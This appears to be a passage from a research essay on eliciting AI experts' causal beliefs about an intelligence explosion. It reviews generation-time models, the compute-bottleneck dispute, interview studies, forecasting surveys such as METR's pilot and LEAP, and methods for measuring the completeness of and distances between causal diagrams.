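Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite. The equation is useful if it describes the years before some limit applies. But he argues that even as an idealisation it makes an asymptote look too easy to reach, because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system helps to design a successor, and developers must then train that successor before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

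If a trip round the loop can never take less than three months, there can be at most four a year. Each trip adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on any given date, however large the gains are. For *A* to reach infinity by some date, the trips must shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Trips that halve each time, taking 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, add up to 24 months. If the *n*th trip instead takes 12/*n* months, giving 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, the trips also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the trips shorten fast enough, *A* reaches infinity even when each trip adds the same amount.

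A minimum generation time keeps *A* finite in the example with *p* = 0.5. Suppose that each trip produces one doubling and takes at least three months. Successive doublings then take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. At month 41, when the original equation gives infinity, *A* is about 170 times its starting level and growing 16-fold a year.

Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For example, if d*A*/d*t* equals *A* × log *A*, then *A* grows doubly exponentially, meaning its exponent rises exponentially. In continuous models, only a narrow set of formulas produces this kind of growth. But if each trip takes a minimum time, it happens whenever the gain per trip grows more than in proportion to *A*, and Ord regards it as the default form of explosive growth. Rising growth rates therefore do not show that an asymptote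 is coming. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue that way without reaching one.

Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The growth rate climbs as AI takes over the research and shortens the loop. When the loop cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, and progress eventually levels off. On a logarithmic axis, this is a gentle straight line that bends up into a steep one and then flattens. An interviewer shown such a curve could ask how short the expert thinks the loop could become. Ord does not offer his result as reassurance, since research that just ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

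### The dispute over compute

The value of *p* depends partly on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labs can use research labour in place of compute. If it is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers can compensate for a fixed stock of chips, for example by choosing better experiments. If it is below 1, the chips cap useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Extra labour eventually stops adding to that effort, so *p* falls from λ − β to −β, which is negative as long as ideas get harder to find. Two experts who draw the same software loop can therefore expect opposite curves because they disagree about the elasticity.

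Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so labs that could easily replace one with the other should have shifted strongly towards compute. Their first model, based on this reasoning, gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. Their second model uses the number of experiments that a lab can run at close to the size of its leading models, and these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10 on the same data. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

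The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model divides research compute by training compute to measure the number of large experiments, so this assumption keeps that number constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also assumed that AI did none of the labs' research before 2025, so their estimates are based only on human researchers.

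Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about getting around the shortage. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, and Forethought argues that they could keep doing so even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. That helps less if experiments have to be almost as large as the leading models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective size of experiments and training runs in proportion, so a lab can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. If small experiments predict large ones well enough that a lab can always use ones a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that number is still a limit unless AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments. An interviewer could ask an expert how small a useful experiment can be, and whether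 she expects that to change as AI improves.

### Why a diagram and a curve can disagree

An expert may draw a reinforcing loop and then a curve that flattens, possibly because people are bad at working out a stock from its flows. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a shop in each of 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus. Almost all could find the minute when the most people entered (96%) or left (95%), but only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and 31% when the fewest were.

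The shop was fullest in minute 13, when the two lines on the graph crossed, because until then more people were entering than leaving. Finding this answer required no calculation. The most common wrong answer, which 29% gave, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Another 17% thought the graph did not contain enough information.

Cronin and colleagues tested several explanations for these mistakes. A graph covering only 12 minutes did not significantly improve the answers, and neither did replacing it with a table or a written description. Students did no better when the problem was about water in a bathtub. In another experiment, 32 students could leave up to an hour early if they answered correctly, but only 16% and 13% correctly answered the two questions about the number of people inside at the first attempt. After six attempts with feedback, 81% and 84% had answered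 them correctly. Earlier, Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, had found that a familiar story about a bank account did not help. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same difficulty among 400 participants.

In the experiment closest to drawing a takeoff curve, 282 students each saw one of eight simple patterns of people entering and leaving a shop, and drew the number inside on a blank graph. Cronin and colleagues marked only the shape of the curve, and 54% of the students got it right. The figure was 83% for the easiest pattern, in which arrivals and departures were both constant, but only 19% when departures were constant and arrivals rose in an S-shape. Of the wrong drawings, 71% exactly matched the shape of arrivals or of arrivals minus departures.

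A takeoff expert would make the same mistake if she expected fewer discoveries each year after 2030 and so drew software efficiency falling instead of rising more slowly. AI researchers may do better with graphs of their own field than the students did with puzzles about shops. But the bathtub and bank account results give little reason to expect familiarity alone to prevent the mistake.

### Asking about a mismatch

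A diagram and a curve can also differ for good reasons. The same software loop produces acceleration when *p* is positive and a slowdown when *p* is negative. The expert may have left a cause, such as a treaty that limits training, out of the diagram because it seemed unrelated to research. She may also have misread the axis, or drawn a compromise between two scenarios.

The interviewer should therefore ask about the mismatch without implying that either drawing is wrong. Calancie and colleagues give similar advice for cases where a drawn trend conflicts with measured data, which they treat as an opportunity to learn why. The question should refer only to what the expert has already drawn:

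| In the diagram | On the curve | A possible question |
|---|---|---|
| A reinforcing loop with nothing to slow it | Efficiency levels off after 2030 | "What happens around 2030?" |
| Scarce compute slows research | Growth keeps speeding up | "What is happening to compute during these years?" |
| Ideas get harder to find | Efficiency falls | "Why would developers need more computing power than the year before?" |

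The researcher keeps the original diagram and curve and records any revision separately, along with the reason for it. Experts whose diagram and curve match should get a similar question about a bend in their curve. Otherwise, only experts with a mismatch get a second chance to think, and their answers may improve for that reason alone.

Software can make the comparison more exact. isee systems' manual *Graphs* describes a modelling program that lets users sketch how a quantity will change and compare the sketch with a simulation. A takeoff researcher could turn the expert's diagram into a simulation, but the simulation would need values for *p*, the generation time and much else that the diagram does not contain. If the researcher chooses these values, a mismatch between the expert's curve and the simulation may reflect those choices rather than the expert's beliefs. It is better for the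 expert to choose them, after she has explained her curve and before she sees the simulated one.

Suppose the expert whose growth rate peaked in 2028 had drawn only a reinforcing software loop. If asked what happens in 2029, she might say that labs run out of chips for experiments, and add a balancing loop. She might say that she expects governments to step in, which would leave her view of the research itself unchanged. Or she might explain that she drew each year's improvement rather than the level reached, in which case the curve needs a new label but the diagram doesn't need to change.

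## What have experts said about takeoff so far?

No published study appears to have asked AI experts to draw causal loops for takeoff, or curves showing how they expect it to unfold. Readers have to piece together experts' views from interviews, forecasts, surveys and joint papers. The nearest precedent is Cremer and Whittlestone's map of AI milestones, but they drew its arrows themselves. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, an online post, likewise uses feedback loops that the model's builders drew themselves.

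### Joint statements

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed causal account of takeoff that a large group of prominent experts has endorsed. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper describes the software loop and four frictions that work against it: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs.

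Chan and his co-authors also judge the evidence on each friction. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, because central estimates of the returns to research effort (*r*) lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, above the threshold of 1. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

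This is almost a causal diagram in words, but it describes the group's view. Each author had to accept the text, but they may weigh the frictions differently. The paper doesn't show, for example, whether Hinton worries more or less about compute than Pachocki does.

A statement from July 2026 is vaguer about causes. According to Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They asked for government support for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). They also wrote that it is hard to predict exactly how much automation will accelerate progress (SiliconANGLE). The signatories therefore agreed that the loop could be dangerous but did not say how strong it would be.

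### Interviews

Interviews come closer to what individuals think. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and participants' suggestions. They asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

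Researchers who find the subject interesting were probably more likely to take part, and the search terms favoured people who had already written about it. A count such as "17 of 25" is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes on parts of research under human direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles by itself. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Participants agreed much less about how long this would take and where it would lead. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to Field. Sceptics more often thought this would first require a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or telling good hypotheses from bad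 ones.

Eleven participants raised compute as a possible constraint and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Participants named variables that could go in a diagram, but didn't always explain how those variables affect one another. The eleven who raised compute include some who saw it as an engineering problem that more investment could solve and others who saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

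The interviewers also suggested part of the causal story to participants. They asked whether participants could imagine AI "feeding back on itself in a positive feedback loop", and gave an example of how it might. Answering yes is weaker evidence than describing such a loop unprompted. The definition of an intelligence explosion that participants heard was also ambiguous. In it, each AI develops the next one faster than the last time, and the result is exponential growth. But if each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential, so two participants could accept the definition while imagining quite different growth curves.

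The best-known result is that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. Participants gave several explanations. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they see the systems exceed expectations firsthand. Companies also have an incentive to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

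The coding may have made the split look larger than it is. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed. For the charts that compare affiliations, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify the transcripts one at a time, and their published example prompt includes the participant's type of organisation. If the other prompts did too, Claude could have classified an ambiguous remark as sceptical because an academic had made it. Reclassifying the transcripts without that label would be a simple check, but the team promised in the consent script to delete them when the research was complete, so it may no longer be possible. The participants' own remarks about the two cultures suggest that the split is real, even if the coding exaggerated it.

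The word "sceptic" covers more than one causal belief. Field and colleagues count 16 transcripts that contain doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. In his later article, Field gives the same number for interviewees who doubted the positive feedback itself. Someone can hold the first doubt without the second. She might expect better AI to speed up AI research, but also expect ideas to get harder to find so quickly that each doubling takes longer than the last. She would include the reinforcing loop in her diagram, but under Field's later description she would be counted as doubting it.

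Two smaller studies separated the timing of automation from its effects. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two thought that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20% to 50% rise in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were closer on coding, at least. Less than two years later, in May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to a figure cited by Chan and colleagues.

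Owen also showed his participants tests of research skill that developers were then preparing for AI. Six of the eight thought that AI able to solve these tests would significantly accelerate AI research. The participants disagreed mostly about when such AI would arrive and how much weaker tools would help in the meantime.

According to Field and colleagues, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson gave five researchers a hypothetical scenario in which AI had fully automated AI research, and discussed what would limit progress and where AI labour would speed it up. Five people are too few to show how common a view is, but the design is useful for studying takeoff because it leaves out timing. A participant who thinks full automation is fifty years away can still explain what she thinks would follow it.

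Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes two views of researchers' current use of AI. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that I. J. Good described, while others see ordinary tools in work that people still direct. Both groups could agree that better AI speeds up research. They may disagree about how much, or about whether faster research leads to AI that can take over more of the work.

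### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

Interviews rarely produce numbers that researchers can compare. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get some by running a pilot survey of ten superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts, and eight people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The eight were not a representative group of AI specialists. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's in a relevant field, and three more had done machine learning research.

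The survey asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over those six years, and matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. A threefold acceleration of exponential growth cubes the annual growth factor.

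Measuring effective compute requires a way to tell when two models perform equally well. In the survey, a hypothetical panel of experts judges this, largely by the models' economic value, because no single benchmark works across such large differences in ability.

The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. These forecasts only indirectly measure belief in the software loop. A sudden boom in chip spending could produce a threefold acceleration without help from AI, although both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2031 should also give a low answer, because it would come after the question's deadline. METR also saw signs in the written explanations that participants had interpreted the question differently.

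Cunningham and colleagues cite the forecasts as a chance of 8% to 20%. The two figures are the medians of different groups, though the range could be mistaken for one group's uncertainty. They list this range beside Clark's May 2026 forecast of a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. A person could consistently believe both forecasts because they are about different events. AI might be able to build its successor while scarce compute kept progress well below three times its old pace.

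### What a conditional forecast reveals

The pilot's more original step was to ask for the same probability under hypothetical conditions. One condition was that tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that "forecasters' estimates" increased to 18% under this condition, which is true only of the superforecasters.

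A conditional forecast shows part of a causal belief, because the forecaster has to say how much one thing depends on another. For example, asking Ana and Ben to assume plentiful chips would have revealed the different beliefs behind their identical forecasts.

A forecast that doesn't move is harder to interpret. The forecaster may think the condition irrelevant, or she may already have expected it. The overall probability of an event is an average of its probability with the condition and without it, weighted by how likely the condition is:

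P(event) = P(event if the condition holds) × P(condition) + P(event if it does not) × (1 − P(condition))

An interviewer who also asks how likely the condition is can therefore work out the last missing number. In these invented examples, the event is a threefold acceleration and the condition is success on month-long projects:

| Forecaster | Overall forecast | Forecast if AI succeeds | Chance that AI succeeds | Implied forecast if it fails |
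|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 8% | 18% | 30% | 3.7% |
| David | 20% | 20.5% | 95% | 10.5% |
| Emma | 20% | 20.5% | 30% | 19.8% |

David and Emma give the same two forecasts, but if the projects failed, David's forecast would fall by nearly half and Emma's would barely change. This is because David thinks the projects matter and already expects them to succeed, while Emma thinks they hardly matter. The pilot's medians can't show whether its experts were more like David or Emma. The formula applies to one person's answers, and the median answers to different questions may come from different experts.

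One of the pilot's results does resemble David's case. Both groups said they would learn little from AI scoring above human level on RE-Bench, METR's collection of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected this by 2027. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would have considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would have remained much more sceptical.

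A conditional forecast can also treat the condition as a cause of faster progress, a sign of it, or both. Carla may raise her forecast because AI that can manage month-long projects would do more research, or because success would show that AI in general was advancing faster than she had thought. To separate the two, the interviewer could ask her to suppose that such AI exists but that the law forbids companies to use it in their own research. If her forecast falls back towards 8%, her reasoning depends on the feedback loop. If it stays near 18%, she was treating such AI mainly as a sign of faster progress.

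Participants may also interpret the same condition differently. The pilot asked about extreme events in society, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every such event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. This may be partly because, in their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were divided on this.

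### Surveys of AI researchers

The pilot had 18 participants. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people, including 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that survey and of a 2022 survey with 738 respondents. Everyone invited had recently published at leading AI venues, so they were experts on AI but not necessarily on forecasting.

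A random subset of respondents rated how likely an argument about an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "even chance (41–60%)" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 232, 386 and 299 people answered in those years, respectively.

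The surveys also asked what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years later, and an 80% chance after thirty years. The answers to all these questions barely changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the date by which respondents thought such machines had a 50% chance of existing moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers as a group seem to have changed their minds much more about when such machines will arrive than about what would follow. But answers about the explosion argument were given in 20-point bands, which could hide a good deal of change.

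The explosion question describes a complete reinforcing loop, but that description came from the survey's designers rather than the respondents. Somebody who answers "even chance" may doubt that AI will speed up its own progress, or may accept that but doubt the factor of ten or the five years. The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept. But the argument concerns technology in general, so a respondent who expects AI software to advance quickly while laboratories and factories lag behind might reject it.

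The wording mattered even more when respondents gave dates. Some of them said when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others said when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the combined forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A second difference in wording cut across the first. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability within a certain number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw medians for 2023:

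| What the survey asked for | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance of automating all tasks 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance by then at only 30%. The occupation answers are much later under both methods, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before the occupation question, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have made some difference.

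A researcher's apparent date for fully automated AI research can therefore shift by decades depending on whether the interviewer asks about tasks or occupations. Adamczewski found that other writers had reported the task result far more widely than the occupation result. His own combined analysis gives a 50% chance by 2073, but he would rather people quoted a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

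Each survey respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve through or near them. Adamczewski gives an example of a poor fit, in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curves show the chance that an event has happened by each year, so they cannot show whether the respondent expects AI progress to speed up or slow down before it happens.

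### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys came years apart, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members new questions every month. LEAP began in 2025 and is due to run for three years. *Wave 2* (2025), the report on its second round, lists answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks. 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part. Think tank staff are the largest of the four groups whose answers determine the panel's "median expert" figures.

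Members usually forecast something measurable at several dates, often giving a range as well as a central value, and explain their answers in writing. The Institute can later score many of the forecasts, and it repeats some questions to see whether answers change. Reporting only the median would hide both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts.

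In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, Forecasting Research Institute staff say they designed the fourth round of questions, asked in November and December 2025, to get forecasts about AI speeding up AI research. They asked about scores on a hard programming test, the share of junior staff among new hires at technology companies, the market value of AI companies per employee, and the capacity of the world's largest data centres. The median expert expected this capacity to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million.

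A takeoff would probably affect all these quantities, but so would other things. In their written explanations for the round, members who made similar forecasts sometimes disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some attributed high valuations and rapid construction to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. News of a market crash should affect these two groups very differently.

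Later rounds came closer to asking about causes. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round that asked for forecasts of harm under different scenarios of AI progress, partly to isolate how much risk rapid progress would add. Like the METR pilot, this round measured how strong forecasters think a link is, in this case between rapid progress and harm, but the researchers chose the link.

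### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

LEAP's first report also contained an error that shows how easily a report can misstate what experts believe. The Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute wrongly reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

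In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that respondents had never given the probability of a scenario. Another critic, who writes as titotal, explained the error in more detail. The Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

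No instrument measures whether progress has been "rapid", so asking about a later vote of the panel gives the Institute an answer it can score. But the share of "rapid" votes someone expects equals the probability they give to rapid progress only in special cases. Suppose Farid gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the whole panel will recognise it if it happens and nobody will claim it if it doesn't. He could answer 23%, the average share he expects, or 0%, the single result he thinks most likely. Gita is sure progress will be moderate but thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, so she could also answer 23%, although she gives rapid progress practically no chance.

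Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario described extremely fast progress. A panelist who expected less progress than that had no scenario that matched her view.

In December, after the correction, a summary by the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still used the original wording and gave the result as a 23% chance. The Institute's later question about AGI avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 80%, and gave 2050 as the median year if it does happen. The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it assumes that the panel will reach such agreement. An expert who gave exactly those answers would see a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%),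 and would not put the chance at 50% until some years later.

### What each study captured

The studies differ in whether the researchers or the experts supplied each part of the causal picture. When the researchers supplied a variable or a loop, we cannot tell from the answers whether the experts would have thought of it themselves.

| Study | Variables | Causal links | Loops | Curves over time | Probabilities |
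|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Whittlestone | Milestones, from experts' interviews | Drawn by the researchers | None | None | None |
| Owen | Research tasks and obstacles, largely from experts | Whether solving certain tests would speed up research | None | None | None |
| Field and colleagues | Constraints and milestones, from experts | In experts' words, without a map | Suggested by the interviewers | Stages described in words | None |
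| METR pilot | Chosen by the researchers | Partly, through conditional forecasts | None | None | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues | Chosen by the researchers | One argument to rate | One, supplied in the question | Chance of a milestone by each year, fitted by analysts | Yes |
| LEAP | Mostly chosen by the researchers | In written explanations and some conditional forecasts | Only where experts mention them | Values at a few dates | Yes |

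LEAP's written explanations are probably the largest untapped source of causal beliefs about AI progress. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them for the main mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. Coders could go further and turn each expert's explanations into a causal diagram, with language models producing the first draft. The diagrams would have gaps, since experts justifying a forecast of data-centre capacity have no reason to mention that ideas are getting harder to find. But each explanation accompanies a numerical forecast, so coders could check whether experts who describe a reinforcing loop also forecast faster progress.

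## How can completeness and accuracy be judged?

LEAP's written explanations could yield hundreds of causal diagrams, and researchers would then have to judge the quality of each one. They can apply three tests, and a diagram can pass any one while failing the others. The tests are whether the diagram matches what the expert believes, whether it covers what a reference model contains, and whether it describes the world accurately.

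Suppose an expert's diagram of takeoff leaves out chip factories. If she thinks factories matter but forgot to mention them, the diagram misrepresents her views. If she has never thought about factories, the diagram represents her views accurately but omits one of Forethought's three loops. And if factories turn out to make no difference to takeoff, the diagram was right to omit them, whatever her reasons.

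### Counting variables, links and loops

The quickest measure of completeness is the size of the diagram. Researchers count its variables, links and loops and compare the totals between experts or between interviews. The totals depend heavily on how finely an expert divides things up. An expert who lists "better data", "better architectures" and "better training methods" has three variables where another has only "algorithmic improvements", but may not know any more.

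Extra arrows don't always reflect extra knowledge either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews experiments in which one thing affected another only through a third, yet participants often believed there was also a direct link. Similarly, a takeoff expert who has drawn a path from chips through experiments to better models might add an arrow straight from chips to better models. This redundant arrow would make her diagram look more complete.

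Loops matter more for takeoff, but their number can grow very fast. Four variables allow 12 arrows, and a diagram with all 12 has 20 loops. An expert who drew it is unlikely to have had 20 feedback processes in mind. Counting the loops she described is probably better than having software find every closed path.

To judge how complete each expert's diagram is, researchers can merge all the diagrams and work out what share of the pool each expert mentioned. Vo, Poole and Courtney (2005), in *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches*, compared three ways of building a group's map and found that merging individual maps worked best at the group level. But the pool also includes everyone's mistakes, and it grows as more experts join, so the same expert's share falls. Counting only the links that at least two or three experts mentioned would reduce both problems, but it would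 also drop ideas that only one expert had.

The share also depends on how much room people had to answer. In *If this, then that, then what?*, Browne and Nabavi asked 30 postgraduate students what would follow from introducing AI in the workplace. In a session of about 45 minutes, the students wrote 131 causal chains, which Browne and Nabavi sorted into 34 groups. The average student wrote about four chains, so could have covered only a small part of the pool. This is weak evidence about what the students knew, because the worksheet had only three boxes for consequences.

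Instead of a pool, researchers could use a published account as the reference, such as the software loop and four frictions in the paper by Chan and colleagues. This works well for students learning a settled subject. But takeoff experts disagree about what belongs in the reference, and an expert with good reasons to think slow training runs won't matter would lose marks for leaving them out.

### Open questions or a list of prompts

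Asking people about each possible causal link can fill gaps in their answers, but it also leads them to report more wrong links. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*. They used everyday objects so that they could check answers against how the objects really work. In the first experiment, 195 people saw labelled pictures of four lamps and a table of what each part does. Some freely drew arrows between the parts. Others answered a question about every pair of parts, such as whether the bulb would still give light if someone removed the cord. The second experiment used ten other objects, including a bicycle and a toilet.

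| | Real links that people reported | Non-existent links that people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps, free drawing | 54% | 12% |
| Lamps, questions | 75% | 18% |
| Other objects, free drawing | 29% | 9% |
| Other objects, questions | 54% | 23% |

On a measure that combines the two columns, asking questions did better than free drawing in both experiments, though in the second the advantage was clear for only three of the ten objects. False links are a bigger problem in a large diagram, where most of the possible links do not exist. Suppose a takeoff diagram has 20 variables and 40 of its 380 possible links are real. At the second experiment's rates, an expert who drew freely would produce about 12 real links and 31 false ones, while an expert who answered questions would produce about 22 real and 78 false. Takeoff experts should do better than members of the public did with objects such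 as a toilet, but they would probably face the same trade-off.

A link in a causal map can be wrong about the world and still accurately record what someone thinks, but that person may not have thought it before being asked. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest that people don't necessarily store a fixed picture of a system and may build one in response to the method. Participants seem to sense this problem. *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) found that asking about every pair of factors produced more elaborate maps than freehand drawing, but participants found the task harder and less engaging, and thought the results less representative.

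Open questions miss beliefs that experts hold, and prompts may give experts beliefs they didn't hold before. Researchers can't avoid both problems, but they can estimate a range for what an expert believed beforehand. They can start with an open question, keep the resulting diagram unchanged, and then ask about a short list of links, marking every arrow that came from a prompt. The first diagram gives a rough lower limit, and the second gives a rough upper limit for the links on the list.

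### How far apart are two diagrams?

Researchers most often measure how much two experts differ, or how much one expert has changed, with the distance ratio. It adds up the differences between two diagrams and divides by the largest possible total. Markóczy and Goldberg (1995) refined the ratio from an earlier version in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*.

Two invented experts, Hana and Ivan, use the same four variables: AI capability, research done by AI, algorithmic improvements, and chips available for experiments. Hana thinks more capable AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Ivan thinks more capable AI attracts customers who use up the chips that researchers need. He also doubts that research done by AI leads to real algorithmic improvements, so he leaves out the arrow between those two variables. A missing arrow counts as a difference of 1, and an arrow with the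 opposite sign counts as 2.

| Arrow | Hana | Ivan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability → research done by AI | + | + | 0 |
| Research done by AI → algorithmic improvements | + | none | 1 |
| Algorithmic improvements → AI capability | + | + | 0 |
| AI capability → chips for experiments | + | − | 2 |
| Chips for experiments → algorithmic improvements | + | + | 0 |
| The other seven possible arrows | none | none | 0 |

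The differences add up to 3. Four variables allow 12 arrows, and each could differ by at most 2, so the largest possible total is 24:

distance ratio = 3 ÷ (2 × 4 × 3) = 0.125

On a scale from 0 to 1, Hana and Ivan look very similar, yet they expect opposite things. Hana's diagram has two reinforcing loops, one through AI research and one through chips, while Ivan's has one balancing loop, through chips. The ratio is low partly because it counts the seven arrows that neither of them drew as agreement. Using only the five arrows that at least one of them drew would give 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, but neither version takes the loops into account.

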